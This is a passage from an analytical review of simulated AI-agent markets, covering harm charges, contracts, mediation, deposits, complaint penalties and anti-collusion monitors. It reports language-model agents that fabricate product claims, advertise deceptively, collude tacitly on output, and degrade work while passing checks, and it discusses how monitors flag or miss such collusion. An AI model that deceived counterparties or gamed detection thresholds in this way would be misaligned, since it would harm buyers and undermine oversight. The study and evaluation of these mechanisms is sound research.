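| 0 | 0.315 | 262.14 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.315 | 229.18 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.315 | 163.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 97.32 | 1 |
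| 0.7 | 0.315 | 31.38 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.315 | −67.51 | 2 |

As *ρ* rises, toxicity stays constant and welfare falls linearly, by almost exactly 33 for every 0.1 added to *ρ*. The agents evidently made the same trades every time and paid more for them. If they had refused trades or improved their work, toxicity would have changed and the fall in welfare would not have been linear.

The last column follows from the payoff formula, which subtracts *ρE* from each party's payoff. The program therefore counts the harm once at *ρ* = 0.5, where each party bears half of it, and twice at *ρ* = 1, where each bears all of it.

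The size of the fall confirms this reading. With a toxicity of 0.315 and *h* = 2, the average trade does outside harm of 0.63. If both parties pay, adding 0.1 to *ρ* takes 0.126 from each trade, so a total fall of 33 implies about 262 trades. The average trade produces a surplus of 0.685 × 2 − 0.315 × 1 = 1.055, so 262 trades produce about 276. Apart from the untaxed baseline, the paper's scenarios with these stakes have a 5% tax, which would leave 262.2, close to the reported welfare of 262.14 without a harm charge. If only one party paid, the same fall would imply twice as many trades and a starting welfare of about 524.

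In this simulation, "welfare" is the sum of the traders' payoffs after tax and harm charges, and nobody receives the tax revenue. Measured properly, the market produces a surplus of about 276 and outside harm of about 165 at every value of *ρ*, so net welfare is about 111, or 97 if the tax counts as a loss.

At *ρ* = 0.5, the two parties together already bear the full harm and still have a net gain of 97. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that making agents bear the full harm is unsustainable at this level of harm. At *ρ* = 1, they are charged 1.26 for each trade that does 0.63 of harm, which is twice the harm and more than the 1.055 they gain from the trade.

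### Surplus and harm in the sweeps

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of total surplus and total harm in the strict scenario. The tax there is 10%, so welfare of 108.50 implies pre-tax payoffs of about 120.6. With the higher stakes, a toxicity of 0.2996 means an average surplus of 1.30 and average harm of 0.90 per trade. This gives about 93 trades and total harm of about 83.

| Setting | Trades | Surplus | Outside harm | Surplus minus harm |
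|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, threshold 0.20 | 37 | 42.5 | 36.7 | 5.8 |
| Strict, threshold 0.35 | 93 | 120.6 | 83.3 | 37.3 |
| Strict, threshold 0.80 | 137 | 163.3 | 134.0 | 29.3 |
| Threshold 0.35, no tax | 103 | 136.2 | 90.5 | 45.7 |

On these estimates, tightening the threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 loses 43 units of surplus and avoids 51 units of harm, an exchange rate of about 0.84 units of surplus per unit of harm. SWARM measures harm and surplus in the same units, so tightening is worthwhile when the rate is below 1, as it is here. Tightening further, from 0.35 to 0.20, has a rate of about 1.7, which is over-tightening. The screening example showed the same pattern.

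The tax looks less wasteful than it did in the sweep, but it still isn't worthwhile. It lowers reported welfare by 27.7. About 12 of that is tax revenue, which is a transfer, and the remaining 15.6 is lost surplus. Total harm also falls by about 7 because there are fewer trades, even though toxicity rises slightly. About 2.2 units of surplus are therefore lost for each unit of harm avoided.

In another run, a 15% tax lowered welfare from 165.1 to 140.0. The paper attributes the fall to reduced trading, but 15% off 165.1 is 140.3, so the tax payments alone could explain almost all of it.

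These estimates assume that reputation and audit penalties contribute little to the reported payoffs. That assumption fits the harm-charge sweep well, but the strict scenario gives reputation a higher weight. If reputation matters more there, the 0.35 threshold's advantage of only 8 units over 0.80 could shrink or reverse. Reputation may also explain part of the improvement when decay is switched off. Payoffs include reputation by definition, so welfare can rise when agents keep their reputation, even without more good trades. The paper's explanation is that decay discourages cooperative agents who rely on the trust they have built up.

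### The purity paradox

The project's website, *SWARM*, describes a "purity paradox" in which markets with only 20% honest agents reach 55% higher welfare than fully honest markets. It also identifies the paradox as a measurement artifact that disappears when *ρ* is 0.5 or more, and reports that honest markets then do 43% better.

At this point the program begins to count all of the harm. Below it, a market can score well by trading a lot and leaving outsiders to bear part of the damage. Suppose an honest market makes 100 trades with *p* = 0.75 and a mostly dishonest one makes 200 trades with *p* = 0.65. With stakes of 2, 1 and 2, the honest market has a surplus of 125 and the dishonest one 190, which is 52% more. But the honest market causes 50 in outside harm and the dishonest one 140. Subtracting this harm once leaves 75 for the honest market and 50 for the dishonest one.

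The threshold dancers' welfare of 354.80, the highest in the paper and almost twice the baseline's 181.38, has a similar explanation. By the same rough arithmetic, these traders did about 280 units of harm, compared with 99 in the baseline. Subtracting that harm leaves the two markets much closer, at about 93 and 82.

### Agents that respond

In the screening example, a fine worked because traders could refuse deals that it made unprofitable. With the same stakes, a harm charge of *ρ* = 0.5 would lead these traders to the same cut-off of *p* = 0.6. At *ρ* = 1, they would refuse every trade with *p* below about 0.71. Refusing the trades just below this cut-off would give up 2 units of surplus for each unit of harm avoided, so even adaptive agents would trade too little if the operator charged both parties to a trade in full.

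The SWARM paper reports a companion experiment in Mesa, a general-purpose tool for simulating agents, in which the bar for accepting a trade could adapt. At *ρ* = 1, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than with a fixed bar. In a version where agents could also learn to improve their work after a rejection, results were better than without learning at every value of *ρ*. The paper therefore attributes the fall from +262 to −67 to the agents' inability to respond, not to the harm charge itself.

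The direction of this result is more informative than its size. If the companion experiment uses the same payoff formula, welfare at *ρ* = 1 counts harm twice, so each unit of harm avoided raises welfare by 2. A percentage change is also hard to interpret for a total that can be close to zero or negative. The reported effect is more than 11 standard deviations, but in a simulation with little randomness, almost any consistent change will look very large by that measure.

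### Tests of the scoring system

Another companion experiment tests whether soft labels can catch a decline that ordinary checks miss. A simulated agent gradually lowered the quality of its work over 579 interactions and cut its costs by 98%, while still passing checks on its acceptance rate and benchmark results. The decline did show up in continuous measures, including the trend in toxicity and the "quality gap" (the average *p* of accepted trades minus that of rejected ones). This is a good argument for monitoring a continuous score, but the scripted agent was not trying to fool that score.

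The paper also applies SWARM's scoring to a few language models from 2024. Agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, made 305 proposals, eight times as many as scripted agents, with similar payoffs and an average *p* of 0.752. The paper cites the similar scores as evidence that its measurements carry over to language models. They may, but at the same acceptance rate and toxicity, eight times as many proposals would cause roughly eight times the total harm.

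In a market with deceptive traders, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 possible deals. The paper interprets this as the behaviour Akerlof's theory predicts, in which buyers who can't judge quality stay away. The model might simply have been cautious, and running it among honest traders would help distinguish between these explanations.

Claude 3.5 models went through 54 episodes with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and none of the 19 comparisons showed a statistically significant decline. The paper describes this as robust alignment, but a sample this small can easily miss a real difference, and the paper notes that its budget for these tests was small.

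The Claude experiments also exposed a flaw in the scoring. Agents explicitly instructed to be safe scored slightly higher on toxicity than the others, because the program rated their wary language as uncooperative. A market that suspended agents based on such a score would wrongly suspend some of its most careful traders.

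## Simulations with language-model agents: rules against cheating

Unlike most of SWARM's traders, a language-model agent can read a rule, work out what cheating would earn and act on the answer. The experiments with such agents are mostly about fraud and broken deals, which harm a party to the trade, so a rule against cheating can raise surplus if it doesn't discourage too many honest trades.

### Eight sets of rules for one market

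Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 agents barter for 200 rounds. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and were told to maximise their own utility, with no obligation to cooperate. Each agent could produce one of three goods. It lost 1 point of utility for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. If two agents swap one unit for one unit, each gains 3 − 1 = 2, so the total surplus is 4. An agent can also take the other's goods and deliver nothing. If it made nothing to deliver, it gains 3 and the victim loses 1, so the total surplus is only 2.

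The 18 agents traded only with each other for the first 50 rounds. Ng and Shen then added scripted cheats that never deliver: 4 at round 51, 4 more at round 101 and 8 more at round 151, which made 16 cheats among 34 traders. They ran this market under eight sets of rules. Each score is the average honest agent's total utility over the rounds.

| Rules | How they work | Rounds 1–50, no scripted cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
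|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades that both sides hand to it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents drop trading partners and ask for new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program watches every agent, then warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| No formal rules | Agents talk to one another and remember past trades | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
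| Contracts | Whoever breaks a signed deal pays the victim 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on each agent's record | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | A victim pays 1 to file, a guilty agent pays 5, and the victim gets 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent spends 1 to take 3 away from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The scripted cheats did surprisingly little damage. With no formal rules, honest agents' utility fell from 318 in the first 50 rounds to 283 in the last 50, when almost half of the traders were cheats. If it had stayed at 318 for every 50 rounds, the total would have been 1,272 instead of 1,209, so the cheats reduced each honest agent's total by only about 63. Agents remembered who had cheated them and could warn the others, which probably limited the damage.

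A rule that only neutralised these cheats could therefore add little, and an expensive one was bound to do worse than no rules. Contracts had cost each honest agent 47 before the first scripted cheat arrived. Contracts did better than the market without rules only in the last 50 rounds, by 4.

Ng and Shen ran each set of rules once, so their data don't show how much a score depends on luck. As a rough guide, *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) reports three runs of the basic version of a different agent market, in which average wealth varied by about 6%. If scores varied as much here, two runs under identical rules would often differ by 100 points. The scores for mediation, the complaints court and sanctions would still be clearly different from the score for the market without rules. Those for governance, contracts and reputation would not, and network rewiring would be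 borderline.

### Contracts and mediation

Under contracts, the number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. One agent had to propose terms and the other had to review and sign them before either could deliver. Agents created 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire unanswered. Of the 3,330 that came due, agents broke 708, or 21%. Ng and Shen argue that trade fell because an honest agent gains little from a penalty for something it wouldn't do anyway, and sees the penalty mainly as a risk. Agents who had paid a penalty for a breach also became less willing to sign again.

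Trades fell by 78%, but honest agents' utility fell by only 7%. The remaining deals must have been much larger, because utility came to about 7.5 per trade and a one-for-one swap yields 4. Compensation for breaches may also have raised honest agents' utility. If scripted cheats committed all 708 breaches against honest agents and paid 6 each time, each honest agent received about 236, a fifth of its total utility. These payments transfer utility from the cheats without adding to the surplus, so contracts may have done worse on surplus than on Ng and Shen's measure.

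Mediation also reduced the number of trades, to 8,330, yet it had the highest score. Before the first round, the agents propose designs for the mediator and vote on them. Each side of a trade can then choose to use the mediator, and if both do, neither can take the goods without giving anything in return. Agents sent 57.8% of their trades through the mediator, and nobody cheated in the rest. The number of trades is a misleading measure here, because the market with no formal rules had more trades, but honest agents' utility there was 1.7 per trade, against about 3.4 with mediation. Many of the trades without formal rules were presumably tiny or ended in theft.

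The mediated market was ahead by 41 before the scripted cheats arrived, so part of the benefit came from safer dealings among the original 18 agents. Its score then rose in every period. The cheats are very unlikely to have caused this rise, and the agents may have become better at using the mediator. The experiment can't separate the effect of the cheats from that of experience because both the number of cheats and the agents' experience grew over time. The gains were also less evenly divided under mediation than under governance. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount, was 0.22 under mediation and 0.07 under governance.

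Contracts did much better in simpler settings. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four short games and found that contracts and mediation were the most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate. In one of the games, the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Without any added rule, the models defected and got a total of 2, when cooperating would have given them 4.

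A contract can fix this, for example by making a lone defector pay the other player 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also earns 1.5, which is more than the 1 each player gets if both defect. Both players therefore do best by cooperating, and neither ever pays the 1.5. A mediator can achieve the same result by cooperating if both players delegate to it and defecting if only one does, so a player who delegates alone gets 1 instead of 0.

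In these games, agreeing a contract takes almost no effort, and the contract covers the only decision there is. In the barter market, each deal needed its own contract, and agents could skip this step by trading directly. The poor result there probably reflects the work of making contracts more than the effect of penalties for breach. A platform could avoid most of that work by applying standard terms to every sale, although neither experiment tested this.

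### Punishments that destroy value

The penalty for breaking a contract transfers 6 from one agent to another. With a costly sanction, one agent spends 1 and another loses 3, and nobody receives either amount, so the market is 4 poorer. A one-for-one swap creates a surplus of 4, so a sanction is worthwhile only if it leads to at least one more such swap. In a successful case in the complaints court, the victim pays a fee of 1 and receives 3, and the cheat pays a fine of 5. The market loses the remaining 3 unless somebody receives it.

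Ng and Shen think these two punishments failed because agents seldom used them. Each agent preferred to let others pay for sanctions, and the fee and the fine for false complaints kept victims out of court. But if agents had ignored the punishments, scores should have been close to those without rules. Instead, in the first 50 rounds, before any scripted cheats arrived, scores were 41% lower with sanctions and 35% lower with the court. Perhaps agents punished one another more than Ng and Shen think, or the threat of punishment made them trade less.

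Better evidence that language models avoid paying to punish comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that Ng and Shen cite. Models in the study could contribute to a common pool that benefited everyone, and could pay to punish those who gave too little. Ordinary models contributed at rates of 69–94%, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before they answer, contributed at rates of 27–63%. Most reasoning models also chose to stay out of the group that allowed punishment, which left both them and the others with less. These models are now old, and the gap may have closed because ordinary models have become less cooperative. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in one-off games whether or not they reasoned first.

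Governance also relies on punishment, but a program carries it out, so no agent has to volunteer. The program acts on patterns, such as an agent cheating in more than 40% of its trades over five rounds. Fines rise from 2 to 6, and a suspension lasts three rounds. Governance cost honest agents nothing on average in the first 50 rounds, and almost all of the governed market's lead over the market without rules came in the last 100, when cheats were common. But the program also penalises agents for producing or trading too little, so it could fine an honest agent that can't find a trading partner.

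### A deposit behind each claim

A mediator can make sure that goods arrive, but not that they are as good as the seller claimed. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy for false claims in a simulation called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, but buyers saw only the claimed quality, a price fixed by the platform, and the seller's ratings.

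In one version of the market, ratings were the only check on sellers. In the other, a seller could also attach a "truth warrant", a deposit of $8 behind a claim of high quality or $2 behind a claim of low quality. A buyer who received something worse than promised could challenge the claim for $1, and the seller then forfeited the deposit to the buyer. The payoffs from a sale are

seller's profit = *P* − *C* − *δE*

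buyer's gain = *V* − *P* + *δ*(*E* − 1)

Here *P* is the price for the claimed quality, *C* is the cost of producing the true quality, *V* is its value to the buyer, and *E* is the deposit. *δ* is 1 after a successful challenge and 0 otherwise.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, honest (cost 4, price 8, value 12) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Low quality, honest (cost 2, price 3, value 4) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
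| Low quality sold as high, no challenge | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Low quality sold as high, deposit forfeited | −2 | 3 | 1 |

A low-quality item creates a surplus of 2 whether or not the seller lies about it, because the lie only moves $5 from the buyer to the seller. Lying reduces surplus by changing what sellers produce. It makes low quality more profitable than high quality, even though a high-quality sale creates four times as much surplus. With a deposit, a seller who lies earns 6 − 8*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of a challenge. Honest high quality brings in 4, so lying is less profitable than honest high quality once *p* exceeds 1/4.

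Averages over five runs were much better with deposits:

| Per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Low-quality units sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' profit ($) | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' gain ($) | 776 | 1,485 |
| Surplus ($) | 2,010 | 3,111 |

Fraud fell by more than two thirds and surplus rose by 55%, so the market with ratings alone is worse on both measures. The 14 remaining frauds earned their sellers $84 in total, or $6 each, which is exactly the profit from an unchallenged lie. Forfeited deposits therefore did not directly produce the improvement. The liars presumably sold without a deposit, as the rules allowed, and buyers still bought from them.

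Greater trust among buyers can't explain the extra sales either, because every unit on offer sold in both versions. For the same reason, Akerlof's problem, in which wary buyers stay away, never arose in this simulation. Sales rose because sellers offered more goods. They used about 92% of their production budgets, up from 64%, and honest high-quality sales rose from 216 to 365 per run. Some of the budget in the ratings-only market may have gone unused because sellers could spend a turn resetting their identity to escape bad ratings instead of listing goods. In tests of that market, they did so in about one turn in ten.

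Deposits helped much less in another set of runs, where sellers could message one another and received news of higher platform fees, a price war or urgent debts. Lei and colleagues intended the news to tempt sellers into cheating, but with ratings alone there were fewer than 10 frauds per run, and adding deposits raised surplus by only 5–8%. In the price war, deposits only reduced frauds from 9.8 to 8.0 per run. The 55% gain is therefore a poor guide to what deposits would achieve in a market where sellers are already fairly honest.

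Deposits also cost honest sellers less in this simulation than they would in practice. Every challenge ends in the right verdict, so an honest seller never forfeits a deposit. Deposits don't come out of the seller's $18 budget for each round either, which leaves enough to make four high-quality units at $4 each. If they did, the seller could make and guarantee only one unit, because each deposit is $8. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that most of the advantage for sellers could then disappear.

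An earlier experiment had tested the same idea with human buyers. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, recruited 250 people for about 5,000 rounds of sales. Lei and colleagues report that the language-model sellers advertised deceptively when ratings were their only restraint, and that deposits reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits.

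The same team's working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes a matching design with 125 people in each type of market and reports no effect on honest sellers' profits. A guaranteed product cost $12 instead of $10, and the extra $2 was a transfer from the buyer to the seller. A warrant raised a product's sales by 0.31 units per round, and each point of net rating raised them by 0.16. The paper concludes that warrants are nearly twice as valuable as reputation, but two more rating points would raise sales about as much as a warrant. Higher sales of guaranteed products also don't prove that surplus rose, because buyers could make at most three purchases per round and may have switched from other sellers.

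### Penalties based on complaints

Deposits work only if someone can later establish whether the seller lied. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for platforms that see only complaints. The sellers in their simulations were language models that wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Under pressure to win sales, the models invented product features at rates of 63–80%, even when instructed to be honest.

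The penalty, called CARP, lowers a seller's reputation score *r*, which runs from 0 to 1 and affects its sales. After each round, the score falls by

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the share of buyers who complain, *τ* is the share the platform tolerates, and *c* sets the overall severity. In the main experiments about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the platform tolerates 7.5%. An honest seller with 5% complaints loses nothing. A seller with 30% pays for the excess of 22.5 percentage points. Buyers check trusted sellers less carefully and so complain less often, and the term *λr* corrects for this. With *λ* at about 3.6, the same excess costs a seller with a perfect score 4.6 times as much as one with a score of zero.

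Honest sellers kept all of their sales under CARP, 96% under three standard ways of scoring reputation, and 91% under a flat penalty. When Yang and colleagues removed only CARP's tolerance for a few complaints, honest sellers kept 89%.

The tolerance also lets sellers get away with some lying. A seller who lies just enough to stay below the limit, like SWARM's threshold dancers, misleads about 2% of buyers. If false complaints become four times as common, the platform has to raise the limit, and such a seller can mislead 12.5% of buyers. Better evidence is the remedy here, as it is with fines.

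CARP had the best overall score of the policies tested, but that score adds only two losses, the share of buyers misled and the share of honest sales lost. It doesn't include the gains from trade, so we can't use it to tell whether penalizing a liar raises surplus. The penalty probably does if the liar's lost customers buy from an honest rival, but it may not if they buy nothing.

The models also barely reacted to the penalty on its own. They fabricated less only when the program followed each fall in their score with a note to consider what might have lowered their reputation and sales. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A real platform doesn't write the instructions for its sellers' agents, so it may not be able to add such a note. Without the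 note, CARP can still protect buyers by sending them to other sellers, much as a partial suspension would. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may work out why their sales have dropped without the note.

### Caution and information among buyers

Buyers can also protect themselves, although they may do so by not buying. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 buyers and 12 sellers, in which several of the sellers were one cheat under different names. When a name's rating fell below 0.3, the cheat replaced it with a new name rated 0.8. The cheat took less than 5% of revenue with three false names and 10–17% with nine. With nine, purchase attempts also fell from about ten per round to six. Part of that drop was unavoidable, since only three honest sellers remained.

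More careful buying reduced the harm from cheating without reducing trade. In a market with six false names, some buyers were told to compare each car's price, description and seller rating with their own past purchases. The cheat's share of revenue fell by about 30% and buyers' losses shrank almost to zero, while trading volume stayed about the same. Honest sellers already had near-perfect ratings and the false names' ratings had fallen to 0.4–0.5, but ordinary buyers hadn't made good use of this information.

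Liu, Shang and Jin's market, called Diagon, shows that extra information can also do damage. In it, 25 agents from five families of language models hire one another for jobs such as coding and data analysis. The buyer judges the finished work and pays between 50% and 100% of the agreed price. Agents who traded ended up with 3.2 times the wealth of agents who did all their own work, even though about 42% of deals ended in a dispute. An operator who insisted on eliminating disputes might well have prevented much of this trade. (The comparison isn't quite like for like, because agents working alone received payment according to objective test scores and had no guaranteed minimum.)

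Liu and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, trade between families fell from 86% to 67% of the total, and the market lost some of the gains from specialisation. Telling agents to be honest led to more disputes and lower pay for contractors, because honest buyers complained about poor work.

Harsher elimination made every measure worse. The basic market removed the poorest agent every six rounds and replaced it with a copy of the richest, and the harsher version replaced three agents every three rounds. Elimination punishes poverty, which is an unreliable sign of cheating when buyers can't judge quality well. For work that scored below half marks, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16). Liu and colleagues ran each variation once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

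### Preventing a breach or punishing it

Rules that make cheating impossible work regardless of how the cheating agent responds to incentives. Mediation works on a scripted agent that ignores penalties and on a language model that doesn't connect its falling sales with its lies. A fine or a lower rating works only if the agent notices it and draws the right conclusion, or if the penalty also keeps customers away.

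*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) gives another example of prevention. Its language-model sellers are experts, like car mechanics, who know better than the customer what needs fixing. In one-time dealings without liability, most experts failed to attract customers consistently. One with a preference for efficiency did, but only by charging ruinously low prices. A liability rule that forced experts to solve the customer's problem brought every customer into the market. Reputation had mixed effects on honesty. Repeated dealings brought customers back but did not reduce the experts' tendency to defraud them. Reputation and similar measures worked less reliably than in a comparable experiment with people.

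A platform can prevent cheating only at the steps it controls. It can hold goods or money until both sides deliver, but it often can't inspect quality before the sale. If quality becomes clear soon afterwards, a deposit can cover the buyer's loss. If the platform never learns the true quality, it has to rely on complaints and accept that some liars will stay below the limit. A market may therefore need both mediation for delivery and deposits for quality, but Ng and Shen tested their rules only one at a time.

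The cost of a rule also depends on who pays it and how often. Contracts require paperwork for every deal, honest or not. A deposit returned after an honest sale costs only the use of the money while it is held, and CARP costs an honest seller nothing as long as false complaints stay within the tolerance. Sanctions and court fees arise only when someone takes action, but each one destroys value.

Mediation's low cost is partly an assumption, because Ng and Shen's mediator charges nothing. Honest agents each did 347 better with mediation than in the market without rules, or about 6,250 better across all 18, and the mediator handled about 4,800 trades. It could therefore have charged up to about 1.3 per mediated trade, a third of the surplus from a one-for-one swap, without leaving honest agents worse off than in the market without rules. The limit is lower if a fee leads agents to skip the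 mediator and risk being cheated.

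## Simulations of collusion: when the harm is itself lost surplus

Mediation, deposits and complaint-based penalties protect a buyer from a seller who lies or fails to deliver, but sellers who collude may deliver exactly what they promised. They do harm by jointly holding back output or keeping prices high, which turns away buyers who would have paid more than the good costs to make. The harm is the surplus lost on those sales, so a rule that restores competition should both reduce harm and raise surplus.

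### Two firms that hold back output

Suppose two firms make the same good at a cost of 10 a unit. If they sell *Q* units in total, the price is 100 − *Q*. Acting together as a monopoly, they earn (90 − *Q*)*Q*, which is highest at 45 units. If they compete, each sells 30 units, because neither can then earn more by changing only its own output. Economists call this the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, and studies of collusion often use it as the competitive benchmark.

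| | Units sold | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint monopoly | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
| Competition | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |

Moving from monopoly to competition lowers profit by 11% and raises total surplus by 18.5%. An analyst who measures welfare by the sellers' profit will report a loss of 225, even though total surplus has risen by 562.5. The lower price on the first 45 units transfers 675 from sellers to buyers. The gain in surplus comes from the 15 extra units, which cost 10 each and are worth between 40 and 55 to their buyers. Enforcement is worthwhile if it uses up less than 562.5.

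### A monitor with fines and suspensions

Language models can collude without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two firms, each run by a language model, decided how much to produce of two goods. In the main setting, each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. The firms often divided the market, each concentrating on one good. Once a firm had left a market, it did not return, although returning would have been profitable in the short run.

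In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies in this market. They formed three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and did 90 runs under each of three regimes. The first had no rules. The second added a written ban on collusion, market division and output restriction to each firm's instructions. The third enforced rules with a monitor and penalties.

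The monitor is an ordinary program that looks for four signs of collusion in the firms' output:

- both firms change output sharply in the same direction at once;
- their quantities stay unusually similar for several rounds;
- one firm dominates the sales of a good;
- a firm concentrates its production on one good.

A firm first gets a warning. If the signs persist, it pays a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and it may eventually be suspended for several rounds. Firms that diversify again can earn credits that reduce their penalties. Ng and Shen adapted this scheme for the governance rule in their barter market.

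Each run receives a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The tier depends on how far one firm's dominance of a good and each firm's specialisation in one good exceed the competitive benchmark. Specialisation more than 150% above the benchmark is enough for a severe rating.

| Regime | Runs with severe collusion | Average tier | Total profit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 | 79,829 |
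| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 | 76,711 |
| Monitor and penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six pairings. The written ban barely helped overall, and with two GPT-5 Mini firms the average tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

The fines were large compared with the gain from colluding. In a full cartel, each firm would earn 1,800 a round, 356 more than under competition. A 35% fine takes 630 of the 1,800, so it removes the incentive to collude if the firm expects to pay it in more than about 56% of rounds. For a 100% fine, the threshold is about 20%.

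Total profit was 16% lower with enforcement than with no rules, but part of that fall came from fines, which are transfers. There were 427 fines in the 90 runs, or 4.7 per run. If every fine were the $200 minimum, fines would account for about $950 of the $13,014 fall in profit per run. If each fine took a firm's whole competitive profit for a round, fines would account for about half of it.

*Institutional AI* reports profit but not consumer surplus, so it does not show how total surplus changed. Profit could have fallen because the firms produced more and charged less, which would raise surplus as in the duopoly example. It could also have fallen because firms moved production to the good they were worse at making, which would lower surplus.

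### Efficient specialisation as a false positive

Dividing a market lets each firm charge a monopoly price for its share. But when the firms' costs differ, specialisation also makes production cheaper. In this market, every unit made by the lower-cost firm instead of its rival saves 10.

The market's demand formula sets the price of each good at 100 minus half the quantity sold. We can use it to compare four possible outcomes per round. In each, the lower-cost firm makes the first quantity of a good and its rival makes the second.

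| Outcome | Output of each good | Buyers' gain | Profit | Total surplus | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 + 26.7 | 2,689 | 2,889 | 5,578 | 0 |
| Specialised, high output | 80 + 5 | 3,613 | 2,875 | 6,488 | 4 |
| Specialised, full cartel | 60 + 0 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 5,400 | 4 |
| Unspecialised cartel | 30 + 30 | 1,800 | 3,000 | 4,800 | 0 |

The second outcome is better for buyers than competition and produces 16% more surplus, yet it gets the same severe rating as the full cartel. The unspecialised cartel produces the least surplus of the four but is rated "no evidence". The monitor might still detect that the cartel's two firms produce the same amounts, but the tier would not reflect it.

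The competitive benchmark only partly answers the objection. Competing firms also specialise somewhat, with the lower-cost firm making 64% of each good, and the tiers count only specialisation beyond that level. But competing firms don't produce at the lowest possible cost. At the benchmark, the higher-cost firm still makes about 27 units of each good, which wastes 533 a round. Any further specialisation counts as a sign of collusion, even if output rises and prices fall.

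The penalties also push firms towards higher costs. To regain good standing, firms have to reduce concentration until the lower-cost firm has at most about 77% of a good's sales. Two firms with the 80 + 5 pattern could comply by shifting production between them without changing total output or prices. Buyers would gain nothing, and production would cost about 284 more each round.

The effect of enforcement on surplus depends on what the ungoverned firms were doing. Replacing a full cartel with competition would add 178 to surplus each round, or 3%, while replacing the 80 + 5 pattern would reduce it by 910, or 14%.

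Some evidence suggests that many of the ungoverned firms were not running a full cartel. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that firms in the earlier experiments often produced more than a monopoly would and settled at roughly 80 and 5. Their profit figures suggest the same. They report a "profit excess" of 26.63 for ungoverned firms, which compares the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round, so total profit equaled about 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. A published notice to firms dates from round 25, so profit averaged at most about 3,190 a round, well below the 3,600 of a full cartel. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms earned less than they would have by competing.

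Lin and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by measuring consumer surplus separately from market division. Many of their models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers. In one run that they call textbook collusion, each good had a single seller and consumer surplus was 27% below the competitive level. Assuming each firm sold only the good it could produce more cheaply, and the firms sold equal amounts, total surplus was within 1% of the competitive level, because the savings in production almost offset the lost sales. Most of the buyers' loss went to the sellers.

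Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their thresholds to keep false positives low. Even so, 81 of the 90 governed runs had at least one sanction, including at least 34 of the 43 that ended with only mild signs of collusion. The sanctions in those 34 or more runs may have stopped collusion early or penalized firms that were already competing. A test with firms known to be competing would help show which explanation is right.

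Suspending one firm carries an additional risk because it leaves the other with a monopoly in both goods. If the remaining firm maximises its profit within its production limit of 100 units, total surplus falls to about 4,290 a round, 23% below the competitive level. The monitor used this penalty only 12 times and blocked another 244 requests for it.

### Penalties for high prices

Rules can target prices instead of market shares. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies on pairs of sellers run by DeepSeek-V3.1. Each unit cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. When told to avoid anything that undermined profitability, the sellers charged 1.73 on average.

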